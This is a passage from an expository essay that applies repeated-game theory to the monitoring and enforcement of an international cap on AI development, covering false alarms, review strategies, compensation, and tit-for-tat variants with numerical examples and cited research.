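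Beyond that point patience achieves very little. However large δ and *L* become, the right side of the condition stays below (d − a)/a, or d/a − 1. The agreement therefore needs

d/a > (T − P)/(R − P),

which is 4/2 = 2 here. An alarm has to be more than twice as likely when a state cheats as when both comply. The weaker of the two indicators that O'Neill compared, with 30% and 20%, has a ratio of 1.5, so no threat to return to the race could make it work.

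There is also a ceiling on what the agreement can be worth. The average payoff per quarter is R − δaK, because each side gets R and expects to lose δaK to false alarms. Deterrence requires δK to be at least (T − R)/(d − a), so the average can be no higher than

R − (T − R)/(d/a − 1).

This limit is 2.87 for the precise monitor and 1.67 for the poor one, and it does not depend on δ. In the MIT course notes *Lectures 5—6*, Wolitzky (2024) derives the same limit for a similar game and explains why patience does not affect it. More patient players can punish less often, but they lose more from each breakdown, and the two effects cancel. The limit applies to every rule under which both sides always act alike, so changing the length or severity of a mutual punishment cannot exceed it.

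Wolitzky also gives a rule that reaches the limit exactly. After an alarm, the parties hold a public lottery that ends the agreement permanently with a fixed probability, which would be about 7.5% with the precise monitor. Governments are unlikely to let a lottery decide whether a treaty survives, but the figure shows that little punishment is needed when the monitor is good.

To do better, the parties have to change the evidence that triggers punishment, or stop making both sides pay for every alarm.

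### Harsher punishment for stronger evidence

The limit depends on *d*/*a*. A state can increase that ratio by raising the alarm threshold, without buying better monitors. A higher threshold also makes detection less likely, so the punishment may have to be longer. The table applies the condition, with δ = 0.95, to the score from the previous section, where cheating raises the average from 0 to 2.5.

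| Threshold | False alarms | Detection | Quarters of punishment needed | Share of time punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 93% | 2 | 24% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 80% | 2 | 9% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 57% | 2 | 2% |
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 31% | 4 | 0.5% |

At the highest threshold the punishment is twice as long, but the parties spend far less time serving it. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti established the general principle for cartels in 1986. Pearce later explained, in a passage reproduced in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), that a milder punishment triggered by a larger set of signals is usually less efficient, because the larger set is a less reliable guide to whether a party behaved well. In the best scheme, each signal leads either to full cooperation or to the worst available punishment.

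The principle requires a punishment severe enough to deter even when it seldom follows cheating. It also requires reliable knowledge of how often innocent conduct produces extreme readings, which nobody has for AI. A threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about once in 185 years if compliant scores follow a bell curve. If a software fault or a sudden surge in demand also produces an extreme score once every twenty years, the false-alarm rate rises to about 1.4% per quarter, and *d*/*a* drops from about 230 to 22. The agreement would survive this, but a state that had made the punishment permanent because it expected a false alarm only once in 185 years would have made a serious mistake.

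### Longer reviews

Pooling evidence over a longer period before deciding whether to punish also helps. Suppose inspectors using the poor monitor keep each quarter's result sealed until the end of a half-year, and the states punish only if both quarters produced an alarm. If both states comply, the probability of punishment is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If one of them cheats in one of the quarters, the probability rises to 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

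The ratio is still 2.5, so the evidence about a single quarter's cheating is no better than before. But one threatened punishment now deters cheating in two quarters, and each state bears the expected loss of 1.33 from false alarms once per half-year instead of once per quarter. With δ = 0.99, the best average payoff rises from 1.67 to about 2.3. A yearly review that requires alarms in three of the four quarters raises it to about 2.5.

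These gains require long punishments. Under the half-yearly review, a false punishment starts once in twelve and a half years on average, but the race that follows must last about seven and a half years to deter cheating. Under the yearly review, it must last about sixteen. At δ = 0.95, neither review deters cheating even if the punishment is permanent, because governments give too little weight to a distant and improbable loss. As Green and Porter point out, Roy Radner, the economist who developed such review strategies, considered players who care only about their average payoff over time. Unlike elected governments, such players can wait indefinitely for a review's result.

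The results must also stay sealed. If the states learn that the first quarter produced no alarm, they know the half-year cannot end in punishment, and either can cheat freely in the second quarter. Public counting rules have the same weakness. Sealing requires inspectors who can keep a secret from the governments that employ them, and it delays the news of a real violation.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) distinguishes three changes that have the same effect when monitoring is perfect: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter delay before accumulated information is reported. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always helps cooperation, but the other two changes make it harder when the interest rate is already low.

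The score illustrates how reacting quickly can make cooperation harder. If the states judge it once a quarter, it separates cheating from compliance by 2.5 standard deviations, and the best average payoff at δ = 0.95 is almost 3. If they judge the same evidence weekly, each week's score separates the two by only 0.7 standard deviations, and the best average payoff falls to 2.76. If they judge it daily, no threshold deters a day of cheating, even with the threat of a permanent race. Wolitzky proves more generally that when this kind of noise is spread evenly over time, players who react at the end of each interval can't cooperate at all if the intervals are short enough.

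Whether frequent reviews work also depends on what the monitors look for. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the signal is a rare incident, such as an informant's report, that becomes more common when somebody cheats. Frequent reviews can work in that case because each incident is informative. In the other, the signal is a rare confirmation of good conduct. Most short periods pass without one even when everybody complies, so its absence is very weak evidence of cheating, and a rule that punishes that absence cannot support cooperation if reviews are frequent. An agreement that relied on occasional certificates of compliance should therefore judge compliance over long periods.

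A long review also suits a rival whose circumstances change. *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection* (Escobar and Llanes, 2015) models players whose private information shifts over time. An apparently hostile act can signal such a shift, and the other players forgive it and adjust, but they count these acts and begin a punishment phase when the number becomes suspiciously high. Some of the breaches in this model are real, so a review can allow for tolerable lapses as well as monitoring errors.

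### Compensation in place of breakdown

In all these schemes both sides lose when an alarm occurs. Green and Porter's firms had no alternative, because a firm that floods the market to punish one suspect hurts every other producer too. States can often penalize just one party, and they can give what it forfeits to the other.

Suppose the inspectors issue a separate finding for each state, with the precise monitor's error rates. A state with an alarm against it pays the other a fixed sum, F, at the end of the quarter. Cheating gains a state 2 and raises its probability of paying by *d* − *a*, so F must be at least

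(T − R)/(d − a) = 2/0.75 ≈ 2.67.

An innocent state pays this in 5% of quarters, an average of 0.13 per quarter, and receives the same amount on average from its equally innocent partner. The payments cancel, so each side's average payoff is 3, as if the monitor never made a mistake. With the poor monitor, the payment rises to 6.67 but still cancels, so an agreement worth 1.66 under mutual punishment is worth 3 with these payments.

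A state must be willing to pay even when it did nothing wrong. Wolitzky's version of the scheme enforces payment by ending cooperation for good if a player refuses. At δ = 0.95, refusing saves 2.67 or 6.67 now, depending on the monitor, and loses 2 in every later quarter, a loss with a present value of 38. Even with the poor monitor, a δ of about 0.77 is enough to make payment worthwhile. The threat of a race remains, but the trigger is a refusal to pay, which everyone can see, so false alarms no longer cause breakdowns.

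The evidence must distinguish one party's cheating from the other's. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows that sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible outcome that is better for each player than the worst the others could impose, provided the monitoring meets certain requirements. The main requirement is that no deviation by one player produces the same pattern of public signals as a deviation by another.

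A single shared alarm can't support compensation, because it doesn't show which party cheated. If State A must pay State B whenever the alarm sounds, A has a reason to comply, but B has a new reason to cheat, since its own cheating makes a payment more likely. If B pays A instead, A has the reason to cheat. With only a shared alarm, the parties are therefore back to punishing both sides. An alarm about unexplained power use at an American or Chinese data centre could support compensation because it implicates one party, but an alarm about an unclaimed cluster of chips in a third country could not.

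The size of the payment depends on the violator's gain, and the victim's harm is a poor guide to it. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) makes the general point that a penalty that only compensates the victim may still leave the violator ahead. Imperfect detection raises the required payment further, which is why the payment under the poor monitor must be more than three times the gain from cheating.

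It is harder to settle what the states could transfer. The calculation assumes that the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses, which is roughly true of money but not of most concessions. Wolitzky notes that players without money can use future play instead, for example by letting the wronged party defect for a time while the other cooperates. With the payoffs used here, each quarter of this arrangement gives the two sides 5 and 0 instead of 3 each, a joint loss of 1, while each quarter of racing gives a joint loss of 4. For advanced AI, the concession might defeat the purpose of the agreement. If the states signed because they thought systems above the cap were dangerous to everyone, letting one of them exceed the cap would harm both states and third parties.

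Compensation also gives each government a financial interest in alarms against the other. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that signals are public and that nobody can manipulate them. In practice, the body that issues findings would have to be independent of both governments and would probably need to prevent the accusing government from choosing the evidence.

### From cartels to arms races and trade

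George Downs, a political scientist, and David Rocke, a statistician, brought this reasoning to relations between states. Downs's 1998 article summarises their conclusions from two books on arms control and trade. When states cannot be sure whether a violation has occurred, tit-for-tat leads them to retaliate for breaches that never happened. Lowering the penalty can reduce the damage, but Downs writes that it is better to raise both the penalty and the trigger, so that a state needs more evidence before it punishes. As in the theory of cartels, the trigger should be higher when the information is more uncertain.

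This advice is hard for politicians to follow because leaders who wait for stronger evidence can be accused of ignoring a rival's violations. An American president who saw a suspicious satellite image and waited for three more would be acting sensibly, but opponents could use the delay in campaign advertisements. For this reason, Downs expects states to adopt too few high-trigger strategies and cooperation to break down more often than it needs to.

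States sometimes choose weak penalties for reasons unrelated to monitoring. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which preceded the World Trade Organization, had enforcement provisions that looked too weak to sustain free trade. Downs and Rocke explain this by governments' uncertainty about their own future. Each government knew that a recession might make protection politically irresistible but could not predict when, and feared that a general escape clause would invite abuse. So they agreed on penalties large enough to discourage frequent violations but small enough to accept when a government most needed to break the rules. A government unsure whether it will want to exceed an AI cap has the same reason to keep penalties low. The consequences may be worse, because a few quarters of unrestrained AI development might do much more lasting harm than a few quarters of protected steel.

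Innocent states can also be punished where there is no formal treaty. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, lists strategic misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control as separate sources of uncertainty between rivals. Better satellites would improve intelligence but do little about the other three. In the simulated arms race of *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, states with biased perceptions try to signal restraint through their conduct alone. Under one strategy, "cautious reciprocity", a state answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. The level of bias was a compromise, because a larger one made tacit bargaining almost impossible and a smaller one would have been historically naive. Such bias is worse than random noise because longer reviews do not average it away.

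The more an agreement demands, the more punishment it needs. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, calculated this for a tariff treaty between two states with δ = 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs two periods of punishment. Even endless punishment cannot support a cut larger than 37.19%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

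False alarms strengthen the case for modest commitments. Green and Porter observe that the firms in their model do best by giving up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer and shorter. Suppose two states choose a looser AI cap that lowers R from 3 to 2.8 but cuts the gain from cheating from 2 to 1. With the poor monitor, the necessary punishment falls from fifteen quarters to four, and the average payoff rises from 1.66 to 2.06. With the precise monitor, the looser cap lowers the average payoff slightly, from 2.83 to 2.72. States with poor monitoring therefore have reason to start with looser limits and tighten them if monitoring improves.

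Some international lawyers and political scientists would avoid punishing the innocent by giving up punishment. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that most breaches come from ambiguous treaty language, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and that consultation and technical help resolve them better than retaliation. If they are right, an agreement could tolerate many false alarms, since each would lead only to consultation.

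Downs and colleagues reply that the good record of compliance comes mostly from treaties that require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. In a later study of fifty environmental agreements, Downs and two colleagues found that thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, while ten specified sanctions or similar measures. Agreements that required deeper cooperation tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74. Downs calls the measure of depth crude, and the correlation reflects the enforcement governments thought they needed, which may differ from what made them comply. Still, a cap that stops a leading AI power from training its next model would be a very deep commitment, and the lawyers' approach has been tried mostly on shallow ones.

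### Would the states call it off?

Green and Porter's answer to the paradox assumes that each state must decide alone whether to join the punishment, but governments can talk to each other. After an alarm with the precise monitor, both states know that neither has cheated, and each would lose about 3.6 from two quarters of racing. Their leaders could agree within a day to ignore the alarm, and both states would be better off.

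A pardon is attractive after any one alarm, but if each side expects one every time, the threat of punishment no longer deters cheating. A state could cheat, gain 2, wait for the alarm and propose a pardon. This objection is more serious than O'Neill's because it doesn't require either government to act alone.

The two-quarter punishment is slightly longer than deterrence requires, so the states could waive it after about 23% of alarms, chosen without regard to guilt, and each would still do better by complying. With the poor monitor, they could waive the fifteen-quarter punishment after only about 2% of alarms. States that expect to be lenient can compensate, up to a point, by agreeing on longer punishments. With the precise monitor, a four-quarter punishment would still deter violations if they waived it after 59% of alarms.

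Ending a punishment on the evidence of an inquiry makes the agreement stronger if the inquiry can separate the innocent from the guilty. Suppose that an inspection after each alarm clears 80% of innocent states and mistakenly clears 20% of guilty ones. The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1% and the effective detection rate falls from 80% to 64%, so the ratio *d*/*a* rises from 16 to 64. Ending a punishment because both sides would prefer to forget the alarm makes the agreement weaker. Outsiders may not be able to tell which has happened, and a cheater will ask for the alarm to be forgotten while claiming that the evidence cleared it.

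Compensation largely avoids the objection. If an alarm against A entitles B to a payment, A would want to cancel the payment but B would not. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (2006) states the general result that if every continuation of the agreement is efficient, the players never unanimously prefer a different equilibrium, whatever has happened so far. Mutual punishment does not meet this condition, because it works by making both sides worse off.

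The World Trade Organization's rules apply the same idea. Downs writes that under the older system, either party to a dispute could veto a panel's report. Since the Uruguay Round of trade talks, a report takes effect unless all members agree to reject it. If the losing state neither withdraws the offending measure nor provides compensation, the winning state is automatically authorised to retaliate. Members can still cancel a penalty, but only if the winning state agrees, and it has the least reason to do so.

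It is uncertain whether two AI powers would renegotiate a mistaken punishment. Leaders who talk regularly and fear the AI race might forgive too quickly, and the threat of punishment would then deter less. The domestic pressure that Downs describes makes forgiveness harder, because a leader who cancels a punishment has to tell the public that the rival did nothing wrong despite the alarm. The evidence for this may be classified, and the rival's own denial will not persuade the public.

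## Cycles of mistaken retaliation and generous tit-for-tat

Green and Porter's scheme requires a report that both states see. If the signals are private, each state must react to what it has seen itself. The simplest rule for doing so is tit-for-tat, in which a state copies its rival's last observed move. It is much milder than grim trigger because a punished state can end the punishment by complying again. But when monitors make mistakes, two states that follow the rule can punish each other for years over a breach that never happened.

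### One error, quarter by quarter

Suppose A and B both use tit-for-tat and both comply in the first quarter, but B's analysts mistake a permitted job in one of A's data centres for a forbidden training run.

| Quarter | A | B | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complies | complies | B misreads A's conduct |
| 2 | complies | exceeds the limit | B retaliates for the supposed breach |
| 3 | exceeds the limit | complies | A retaliates for quarter 2, while B copies A's compliance in quarter 2 |
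| 4 | complies | exceeds the limit | B retaliates for quarter 3, while A copies B's compliance in quarter 3 |
| 5 | exceeds the limit | complies | The pattern repeats |

An implementation error has the same effect. If a company in A starts an unauthorised run, B correctly sees a breach and retaliates a quarter later, and A then copies B.

From the second quarter on, each state alternates between getting 5 and 0, which averages 2.5 instead of 3. One of the two states is now above the limit in every quarter, which may defeat the purpose of the agreement even though the drop in the average looks small.

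Only another error can break the pattern. In quarter 4, A complies and B exceeds the limit, so in the next quarter A should retaliate and B should comply. If A's monitors miss B's breach, A complies too, and both sides return to compliance. If B's monitors instead raise a second false alarm, B exceeds the limit again just as A retaliates, and both are racing. The race lasts until one side misses a breach, and then alternating retaliation resumes. When the two kinds of error are equally likely, a second error is as likely to cause a race as to restore compliance.

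### The long-run average

Let *e* be the probability that a state misreads its rival in any quarter, through a false alarm or a missed violation, and suppose the two states' errors are independent. Each quarter the agreement is in one of four situations, and the table gives the probability of each transition from one quarter to the next.

| This quarter | Next: both comply | Next: only B cheats | Next: only A cheats | Next: both cheat |
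|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | (1 − e)² | e(1 − e) | e(1 − e) | e² |
| Only B cheats | e(1 − e) | e² | (1 − e)² | e(1 − e) |
| Only A cheats | e(1 − e) | (1 − e)² | e² | e(1 − e) |
| Both cheat | e² | e(1 − e) | e(1 − e) | (1 − e)² |

Every column adds up to 1. Now imagine a large number of such agreements with 25% of them in each situation. The share in any situation next quarter is 25% times the sum of its column, which is 25% again, so equal shares persist. And because errors can eventually lead from any situation to any other, every agreement spends a quarter of its time in each one in the long run, wherever it started. Each side's average payoff is therefore

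(T + R + P + S) / 4 = (5 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 2.25.

In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, Molander (1985) showed that even an arbitrarily low rate of error drastically worsens the performance of tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players then do only as well as two players who choose by tossing coins. In *Another side of Tit For Tat. Verifying an article from the 1980s*, Glynatsi (2017) checked this by simulation and found that a tit-for-tat player scored no better against another tit-for-tat player than against a random opponent.

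The error rate still determines how soon the damage arrives. B copies A's move, A copies B's copy, and so on, so the agreement consists of two separate chains of copied moves, and each error flips one of them. After *n* quarters, the expected payoff to each side is

2.25 + x − x²/4, where x = (1 − 2e)^n.

With an error rate of 2%, this has fallen to 2.44 after ten years. With an error rate of 0.2%, it is still 2.92, and the treaty might expire or be renegotiated before tit-for-tat did much harm. Tit-for-tat also remains much better than grim trigger, under which either side's first false alarm ends the agreement for good. At *e* = 0.02 and δ = 0.95, the discounted average is 2.72 under tit-for-tat and 2.14 under grim trigger.

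### When false alarms outnumber missed violations

Real monitors rarely make both errors equally often. False alarms start the retaliation and missed violations end it, so what matters is the balance between them. A chain of copied moves switches from compliance to cheating with probability *a* and back with probability 1 − *d*. In the long run, each state therefore complies in a share of quarters

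c = (1 − d) / (a + 1 − d),

and its average payoff, with the numbers used here, is 1 + 3c − c².

With the precise monitor from the previous section, which has 80% detection and 5% false alarms, the share of compliance *c* is 80% and the payoff is 2.76. If engineers raise detection to 98% and leave false alarms at 5%, *c* drops to 29% and the payoff to 1.78, because the states now notice almost every mistaken retaliation and retaliate in turn. With perfect detection and any false alarms, two tit-for-tat states end up in a permanent race.

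Signorino (1996) studied this asymmetry in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, using simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Negative noise, which makes conduct look worse than it is, pushed easily provoked strategies into perpetual defection or out-of-step retaliation. Positive noise, which makes conduct look better than it is, helped forgiving strategies escape both conditions but also exposed them to exploitation. Symmetric noise combined the two effects. Contrite tit-for-tat, which accepts punishment for its own breach without retaliating, was generally among the best performers. Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod also tested it in a noisy tournament in 1995.

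A state can respond to this by keeping the better monitor and deliberately letting some retaliations pass. It should not buy a worse monitor instead, because a missed violation helps a cheater as much as it helps an innocent rival caught in a cycle. If the state overlooks about 18% of the breaches it sees with the 98% monitor, 20% of its rival's breaches go unanswered, as with the old monitor. The payoff is then 2.80, slightly more than the original 2.76, because the state also overlooks some false alarms.

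### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat with this kind of forgiveness built in. A state that uses it always answers compliance with compliance, but after an apparent breach it complies anyway with a fixed probability *g*. Molander showed that a state can be somewhat generous without risking exploitation. The limit is

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Each term marks the point at which one way of cheating starts to benefit the cheater. Suppose A uses generous tit-for-tat and always sees B's moves correctly. A's next move depends only on B's last one, so B only needs to consider cheating every other quarter or every quarter.

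Suppose B cheats every other quarter. Each time B cheats, A complies because it saw B comply the quarter before, so B gains T − R = 2. In the following quarter B complies, but A retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, and B loses R − S = 3 if it does. B gains overall from cheating when 2 exceeds 3(1 − *g*), which happens when *g* is above 1/3, the value of the first term.

If B cheats every quarter, it gets T when A forgives it, which happens with probability *g*, and P when A retaliates. B's average is 5*g* + (1 − *g*), or 1 + 4*g*. When *g* is above the second term, 1/2, this exceeds the 3 B would get by complying.

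The smaller number sets the limit, so a state can safely forgive one breach in three. Alternating between breach and compliance is the better way to cheat here because the cheater accepts its punishment in a quarter when it complies, and each new breach follows a clean record. Impatience lowers the limit to about 30% at δ = 0.95 and 26% at δ = 0.9, because the gain from cheating comes a quarter before the loss. A smaller gain raises the limit. Under the looser AI cap considered earlier, with R = 2.8 and a gain of only 1, both terms are 64%.

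Forgiveness shortens the cycles considerably. After an error, the first retaliation comes with probability 2/3, the next with probability 2/3 × 2/3, and so on. The expected number of retaliations is

2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = (2/3) / (1/3) = 2.

If each state forgives a defection with probability *g*, an error leads to an average of (1 − *g*)/*g* retaliations. When *g* is 1/3, the average is two, though a third of errors lead to none and about a fifth lead to four or more. Each retaliation replaces payoffs of 3 and 3 with 5 and 0, which lowers the two states' combined payoff by 1, so the retaliations after an error lower it by 2 on average.

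The next table shows the benefit and risk of forgiveness at an error rate of 2%. The last two columns show what a rival would get by cheating against a state that forgives at the given rate.

| Breaches forgiven | Retaliations per error | Payoff if both use the rule | Rival cheats every other quarter | Rival cheats every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no end until another error | 2.25 | 2.49 | 1.08 |
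| 10% | 9 | 2.85 | 2.64 | 1.47 |
| 20% | 4 | 2.93 | 2.79 | 1.86 |
| 33% | 2 | 2.96 | 2.99 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.04 |

Forgiving 10% of apparent breaches brings most of the benefit. Raising the rate from one-third to one-half adds only 0.02 to the payoff and makes cheating clearly profitable. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bendor, 1993) found a similar sharp trade-off between cooperating and avoiding exploitation whenever monitoring is imperfect. A government unsure of its rival's payoffs could forgive 10 or 20% of apparent breaches and stay well below the rate at which cheating starts to pay off.

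If one-third of detected violations are forgiven, a rival that alternates between cheating and complying already does slightly better than one that always complies, because missed violations also go unpunished. With 2% errors, the highest forgiveness rate that still deters this rival is 31%. With the precise monitor, which misses one breach in five, the limit is about 13%, or 9% for a government with a δ of 0.95. With the poor monitor, which has 50% detection and 20% false alarms, even strict tit-for-tat fails to deter cheating, so any forgiveness is too much. Against strict tit-for-tat, a rival that cheated every quarter would have an average payoff of 3, compared with 2.4 for one that always complied.

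A state can forgive out of self-interest. If its rival uses strict tit-for-tat and both have a 2% error rate, a state that complies every quarter averages a payoff of 2.94, while one that copies its rival averages 2.25. But forgiving has this advantage only because the rival is strict. If the rival forgives more than the limit, the state has an incentive to cheat.

Forgiveness has to be random, because a rival could exploit a fixed pattern. But a minister would find it hard to tell parliament that the government had ignored a suspected violation because of a random draw.

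### Evidence from tournaments

Tit-for-tat's reputation comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Axelrod held around 1980. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, used the same four payoffs as here, and had every program play every other. Tit-for-tat won both times, but in these tournaments every move was registered correctly by the opposing program.

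In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a tournament of 13 strategies with noise added, and tit-for-tat did rather badly. The effective strategies were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber found that human subjects in noisy laboratory games also did well with lenient strategies.

A recent reproduction supports the original result but complicates the result with noise. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the surviving code for all 63 entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so a different strategy might have become famous if the random numbers in 1980 had been different. Borufsen's program resembles tit-for-tat, but it has ways to escape alternating retaliation, and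 every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent is mostly defecting or playing at random.

When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of flipping, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and the ranking changed substantially. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. But the new winner cooperated only 61% of the time, and strategies generally did better if they cooperated less than their opponents, which is the opposite of what Bendor and colleagues had found.

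The difference probably lies in the opponents. Axelrod's contestants wrote their programs for a game without errors, and Knight and colleagues concede that testing them under noise is not entirely fair. Against programs that handle errors badly, a player can do better by being a little less cooperative than they are. Strict tit-for-tat copes poorly with noise in both tournaments, but neither shows how generous a particular state should be, because the ranking depends on who else enters. Two AI powers would each face one known rival for years, so a rule's performance against itself and against a determined cheater matters more to them than its tournament ranking. The calculations above address both cases directly.

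### Evidence from evolution and learning

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund also arrived at generous tit-for-tat in 1992, by simulating evolution in a population of 100 strategies. Each strategy had one probability of cooperating after the other side cooperated and another after it defected. Strategies with higher payoffs became more common in the next generation. In most runs, strategies that always defected took over. When one of the initial strategies was very close to tit-for-tat, defectors still spread at first, but once they had eliminated the strategies they could exploit, the near-tit-for-tat players recovered and displaced them. More forgiving strategies then replaced tit-for-tat, and evolution stopped at the one that always repaid cooperation and forgave about a third of defections, which is Molander's limit for these payoffs.

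Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, reproduced the result with 121 strategies. Near-tit-for-tat had effectively eliminated the defectors by the 250th generation, after which strategies that forgave 10%, 20% and finally 30% of defections took over in turn. But the eventual winner had at one stage shrunk to less than a trillionth of its initial share, so in a real population it would have died out unless there were hundreds of trillions of players. When Grim placed the players on a grid where each met only its neighbours, still more generous strategies did best, forgiving about two-thirds of defections. One-third is therefore not the best rate of forgiveness in every setting, but two rival states that forgive more than that have no cluster of generous neighbours to protect them.

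Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, reached a similar result from different assumptions. They simulated 2,500 learners, each of which repeatedly adjusted its strategy in the direction that most improved its own payoff. In their game, a player who cooperates loses *c* and the other player gains *b*, so both terms of Molander's formula reduce to 1 − *c*/*b*. When all the learners adjusted at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. When the rates varied, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, with forgiveness just below 1 − *c*/*b*. Forgiveness collapsed at first in both cases, but when the rates varied, the slow learners were still reciprocating cooperation at that point, which made cooperating worthwhile for the others.

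The same model explains why forgiveness stops increasing at the limit. A learner gains by cooperating more as long as its partner's responses to cooperation and to defection differ by more than *c*/*b*. That difference shrinks as the population becomes more forgiving, and at the limit the gain disappears.

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, gave the players more complex strategies, including some that used the last two rounds. Small populations often remained stuck in defection, but populations of 1,000 or more with frequent mutation evolved to nearly full cooperation. When cooperation broke down, it was usually because reciprocators had gradually become so lenient that defectors could exploit them. Officials overseeing a treaty could also become too lenient. After a decade without a real violation, they may get used to explaining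 alarms away, and each decision to do so will look correct.

These studies support moderate forgiveness as a response to mistakes and confirm that too much forgiveness invites cheating. They are much weaker evidence about whether two particular governments would find the right amount, because governments do not evolve through reproduction and have few chances to learn from a failed treaty.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

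Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, can stop a cycle of retaliation without relying on forgiveness. A player complies if both sides made the same move last time and defects if their moves differed. The strategy is called win-stay, lose-shift because a player repeats its move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0.

As in the earlier false alarm, both comply in quarter 1, but B thinks that A cheated. B therefore believes the moves differed and exceeds the limit in quarter 2, while A complies. Both now see that their moves differed, so both exceed the limit in quarter 3. Those moves match, so both comply in quarter 4. Mutual compliance returns after two quarters of violations, without an inquiry, an apology or a random draw.

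With 2% errors, two states that use this rule average 2.90 each, far better than with strict tit-for-tat. They do slightly worse than with generous tit-for-tat at its limit because both sides race for one quarter during each repair, so an error lowers the pair's total payoff by 5 instead of 2.

The rule is much weaker against a cheater. If B cheats every quarter, A alternates between complying and defecting, because it switches after every bad result. B gets 5 and 1 alternately, an average of 3, which is what it would get by complying. A gets 0 and 1, an average of 0.5, which is half of what it would get in an open race. Cheating once and then returning to the rule gains B 2 now and loses it 2 the next quarter, so with these payoffs any government that discounts the future at all would rather cheat. A one-quarter punishment was also too short in the cartel model, for much the same reason.

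Win-stay, lose-shift also exploits trusting partners. A state that breaks the limit by accident and meets no retaliation gets a payoff of 5, treats this as a success and keeps breaking the limit. In an evolving population this can be useful, because it stops unconditional cooperators from spreading, which would make room for defectors. Between two states, an implementation error can become policy if the other side fails to detect it.

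Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund note in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (1997) that win-stay, lose-shift and generous tit-for-tat both correct errors quickly but do very poorly among defectors. Both need a stricter strategy to establish cooperation first. For an AI agreement, this suggests starting close to strict tit-for-tat while the states are unsure of each other, and forgiving more once each has a record of compliance.

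### How conflict spirals start and end

A state that follows any of these rules draws no conclusions about its rival's character, so forgiving a single retaliation can end a cycle. Governments, however, do draw such conclusions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use the term "conflict spiral" for an extended period of conflict that grows out of one misperception. The spiral persists because neither side knows about the misperception, so each takes the other's reactions as evidence of hostility, and soon each can point to real hostile acts by the other.

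The two sides also disagree about when the conflict began. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army, who says that each party begins its account with the other's violence. In the first table of this section, A would honestly date the dispute from quarter 2, and B would honestly date it from quarter 1.

They also cite evidence that distrust matters outside the model. Researchers found that Croatian villages within range of Serbian radio, which carried nationalist programmes meant for Serbs, voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties. Rival AI powers overhear each other's domestic rhetoric in much the same way, so a speech about winning the AI race may affect how foreign analysts interpret the next ambiguous electricity bill.

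A spiral can end when conflict stops being good evidence of hostility. This happens in the version of their model with short memories, which might describe a new generation of leaders who know that relations are bad but not how they became so. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is hostile, that a state misreads a peaceful rival in 2% of quarters, and that conflict persists once it starts. A hostile signal in the first quarter raises the probability of a hostile rival from 10% to 85%. Over ten years, though, even two peaceful states would have a 55% chance of entering conflict by accident. A new leader who finds the states in conflict at that point, without knowing when it began, should therefore put the probability of a hostile rival at only 17%.

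If a state considers a peaceful move worth the risk once that probability falls below 20%, it waits seven and a half years to make one. If misreadings occur in only 1% of quarters, it waits nearly fifteen years, because an accident takes longer to become a plausible explanation.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate the pattern with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought civil wars in 1851, 1854 and 1859–63, and four more times by 1902. The fighting resumed after about four decades of relative peace. The example shows conflict stopping and restarting, but it cannot show that fading memories caused the pauses, because many other things changed in Colombia over that period.

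Intelligence services keep archives, so real governments forget less than those in the model. Waiting seven years for suspicion to fade would also help little in a field that changes as fast as AI. An agreement could instead set dates on which both sides return to compliance regardless of either side's record. A state that planned to cheat would then do best to cheat in the last quarter before one of those dates, when the other side would have no time to retaliate.

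## Contrite tit-for-tat and the need for a shared record

Generous tit-for-tat relies on the injured state to end a cycle of retaliation by leaving a breach unpunished. Contrite tit-for-tat relies instead on the state that committed the breach, which keeps complying while the other side retaliates. This repairs a real breach faster than moderate forgiveness does and gives a cheater no extra benefit, but it works only if the offender knows that it has committed a breach.

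### Standing

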